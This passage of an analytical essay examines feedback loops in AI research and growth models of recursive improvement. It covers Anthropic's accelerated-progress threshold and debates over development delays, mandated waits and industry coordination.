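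This objection matters a great deal for predicting what would happen with a fixed number of processors because, if it is right, the research loop would be weaker than METR's figure suggests. It matters less for the commercial loop. If Anthropic bought the processors because AI had made its researchers more productive, and paid for them by selling AI, the extra computing power is part of the feedback.

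Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in capability in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which is less than outsiders had usually estimated. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A firm can use a large amount of it on experiments to reduce the amount its training runs need, so processors remain worth competing for even if the largest training runs stop growing.

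Some algorithms also depend on growth in computing power. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) describes a hypothetical design that improves efficiency by only 10 per cent in a training run of 10^20 operations but fourfold in one of 10^25. Part of what looks like progress in algorithms would then stop if training runs stopped growing. Davidson thinks this weakens the loop only slightly, because AI companies probably measure progress every few months, and their training runs do not grow enough in that time to distort the measurement much.

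### A threshold that Anthropic says it has met

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" caused by AI. The threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI and not from other inputs, such as faster growth in computing power.

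In early November 2026, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. The statement appeared in its S-1, the document a company files with the US authorities before it sells shares to the public. Cotra concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In an amended S-1 on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met it. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

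METR's measurements therefore remain better evidence of what has already happened than the filing, in which Anthropic admits where it thinks it is going. The two organisations also read the earlier evidence differently. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

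### When would the loop accelerate on its own?

After progress doubles in speed, it may stay at that speed or keep accelerating. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) derive a condition that separates these outcomes. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if the growth rate keeps rising while outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute, stay fixed.

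Their condition uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1 per cent. In simplified notation, the loop accelerates on its own if

p + qr > 1.

Here p is the effect of existing algorithms on the rate at which people find better ones. It is usually below 1 because ideas get harder to find. The effect of AI capability on that rate is q, and the effect of better algorithms on AI capability is r, so the product qr is the strength of the research loop. The sum p + qr is the exponent φ of the general growth equation when capability in that equation is measured as the efficiency of algorithms. If p = 0.4, q = 0.8 and r = 0.5, the sum is 0.8, and growth slows unless outside inputs increase. If AI becomes more useful in research and q rises to 1.4, the sum is 1.1 and growth accelerates.

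Any scarce input can lower q or r. Cunningham and colleagues discuss five bottlenecks.

- Human labour limits research if AI can do only some of the tasks, for example because it lacks the judgement to choose good problems.
- Computing power for experiments limits how many ideas a firm can test.
- Computing power for running models limits how many AI researchers it can use.
- Computing power for training limits how much capability it gets from better algorithms.
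- A shortage of good data can do the same.

The commercial loop can relieve some of these shortages. In an extended version of the model, AI raises economic output, which pays for more computing power and data. But the commercial and research loops depend on different skills. AI might become much better at optimising AI research while improving slowly at the broader work that customers pay for. The research loop would then get stronger without bringing in much more revenue.

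Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They calculate from engineers' reports that the actual figure has been about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. At that rate, a ten-point increase multiplies research productivity by 2.4, compared with 4 at the self-sustaining threshold. They consider the calculation rough and see evidence that the figure has been rising.

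Dividing 9 by 15 also gives a value of about 0.6 for Burtsev's reproduction number R, which is the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which progress gets harder. Each improvement would therefore lead to further improvements only 60 per cent as large.

Even so, in a standard growth model whose outside inputs grow steadily, feedback with R below 1 eventually multiplies the rate of progress by

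1/(1 − R).

With R = 0.5 the rate doubles and stays there, and with R = 0.6 it rises to 2.5 times its original level. The doubled pace that METR found could therefore come from a loop too weak to accelerate on its own, or from a stronger loop at an early stage. A few more years of measurements, or a direct estimate of R, would distinguish these possibilities much better than the size of the current speed-up.

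Burtsev's model shows why even a strong loop may not last. Research gets harder as capability approaches the limit of what current methods can achieve. If x is capability and X is that limit, the model sets the rate at which progress gets harder to

σ = β/(X − x),

where β controls how steeply the difficulty rises. Suppose that X = 1 and β = 2, and that the feedback has a constant strength of 4. R is then 2(1 − x). It starts at 2, falls to 1 when capability is halfway to the limit, and goes on falling. Improvements amplify each other only over the first half. A new kind of AI design could raise X and start another such period, so the limit need not be permanent.

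A firm can also strengthen its feedback without better researchers or more processors by moving more of its improvements through testing and review into the next model. Burtsev notes that people can remain heavily involved as long as they evaluate and integrate AI's contributions efficiently.

### The time for one round

Both thresholds concern the size of each gain. Ord proved that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the time each round takes also shrinks towards zero fast enough.

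If the first round of the loop takes six months and each later round takes 20 per cent less time than the one before, the rounds last 6, 4.8, 3.8 and 3.1 months, and so on. Infinitely many rounds would fit into 6/(1 − 0.8) = 30 months, so capability would become infinite within that time even if each round added only a fixed amount. But if no round can take less than a month, the rounds reach that limit after about 25 months, and the loop then runs twelve times a year. Capability can still grow enormously, but it doesn't become infinite in a finite time.

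Rounds can also shrink too slowly for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite period. If they last 6 months, then 6/2, 6/3, 6/4 and so on, their length approaches zero, but their total length has no upper limit.

Ord also finds that capability can grow faster than any exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time. In the continuous version of the model, capability A grows at a rate f(A), and the time it takes to reach infinity is the integral of dA/f(A). That time is finite if f(A) = A² but infinite if f(A) = A log A. A population of AI researchers could grow in this second way if each researcher's contribution rose with the logarithm of the number of colleagues. Ord regards this as a narrow case in the continuous model, but the limits on generation time make it considerably wider.

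In a related result, Burtsev finds that a self-amplifying gain can grow by at most a factor of R in each round, however much research a firm does. If R = 1.5, the most it can grow in a year is a factor of 1.5², or 2.25, with six-month rounds and 1.5⁴, or about 5, with three-month rounds. A company in a close race therefore has a strong reason to shorten its development cycle, which can speed up a self-amplifying loop more than adding staff would.

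The research loop may get faster as AI takes over programming and testing. The commercial loop has much less room to speed up because it still depends on how quickly customers pay and how quickly companies can build chips and power stations.

### Who is aiming at better AI?

None of these models requires an AI system that wants to improve itself. In Cunningham and colleagues' equations, AI is an input to research, like laboratory equipment. A coding agent that fixes an error in a training program contributes to the loop even if its instructions mention only that error. Drexler's services model described AI development in much the same way.

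Many people in the loop are not trying to improve AI either. A shop that pays for a coding model wants a working website, and its payment helps fund the next model whether or not the owner cares about AI progress. An AI firm interested only in profit would have reason to reinvest some of that money in research, as Hoffman's model showed.

The AI companies, however, openly seek more capable AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive writes that these companies have for years used AI models to make their chips' calculations more efficient and to write code that filters training data (Amodei, 2026). The industry is therefore strong evidence that improvement can be recursive. It is not evidence that this can happen without anyone intending AI to improve, and nobody can rerun the industry without that intention to find out.

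But firms may want better models without wanting progress to speed up as much as it does. Kaplan writes that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and Amodei thinks the industry needs to slow down. Both work for a company whose progress has roughly doubled in speed. If each firm would prefer a slower pace but none will slow down alone, competition speeds up progress more than any firm wants. This is a narrower claim than saying that AI systems improve without a goal of improvement, and it depends on how free the firms are to choose their pace.

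### Can one company slow down?

In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. Anthropic wanted the time to protect its models better against theft and to improve their alignment, or how reliably they behave as their developers intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. He considered six weeks a substantial sacrifice because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

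The decision is evidence against the strongest claim about competition, that it prevents a leading company from accepting any delay. But a short delay is a weak test of competitive pressure, because a company two months ahead of its nearest rival still leads after waiting six weeks. If it waits another six weeks, it falls behind unless its rivals also slow down.

The delay also has little effect on when AI becomes dangerous. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports a median effect of two to three days, estimated with a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Research continues during the six-week delay, so the later training run can use better methods. If algorithms become three times as efficient in a year, six more weeks of research let the same computing power achieve about 14 per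 cent more.

Waiting before each new model helps with research would slow the loop more. Amodei proposes a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may be used to improve later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The AI Futures Project has estimated the effect of each measure on two milestones: AI that can fully automate AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

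| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very uncertain forecasts. The estimate for the longer wait also assumes, generously, that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's wording would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a firm might be able to avoid the rule by improving its models in many small steps.

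Ord's result shows why a repeated wait slows progress more than a single delay. If each round of the research loop includes a 60-day wait, a company can complete at most about six rounds a year, however good its AI becomes. The pretraining delay lengthens only one round, and all later rounds can still get shorter.

Whether a company that slows down loses its place depends on customers and investors. Hendrycks expected competition to favour the least cautious developers. Amodei accepts that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom, but argues that it can also reward caution. Some recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice. When several of them tell the companies they turned down, those companies take more interest in the practice. Amodei also says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Its revenue has still grown faster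 than OpenAI's, so these choices have not visibly hurt it commercially so far. But Anthropic is a single company with popular products, and it might have grown even faster without those sacrifices.

Companies could also slow down together. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A company would not go past a limit until it could better understand and monitor what its models do. It would lose much less by waiting if the others kept to the same limits. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's own loss figures, but pointed out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A limit on loss alone would therefore let companies keep competing in that stage, which produces many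 of the skills AI research needs.

Lifland argues that agreements among American companies would not be enough and that an international agreement would probably be needed, because making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. The AI Futures Project wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research than block models at particular levels of capability. Tadepalli's analysis supports such limits, since a company whose researchers have become more productive needs more computing power to test their ideas.
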